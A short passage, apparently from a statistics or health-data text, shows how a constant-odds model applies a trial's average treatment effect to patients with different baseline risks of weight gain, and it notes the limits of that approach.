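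A simple version would combine a risk model with the average effect from a trial, much like the constant-odds model for the student reminders. Suppose a trial found that a treatment reduces the odds of weight gain by a quarter, and that the reduction is the same for everybody. An 80% risk would fall to 75%, and a 20% risk to about 16%. Both patients would benefit almost equally, so Krishnadas and colleagues would be right that the score makes little difference to this decision. The calculation avoids confounding in the records, but it can't show which of two patients with the same risk would respond better. Finding that out would take a trial large enough to compare the treatment's effects in different kinds of patient.
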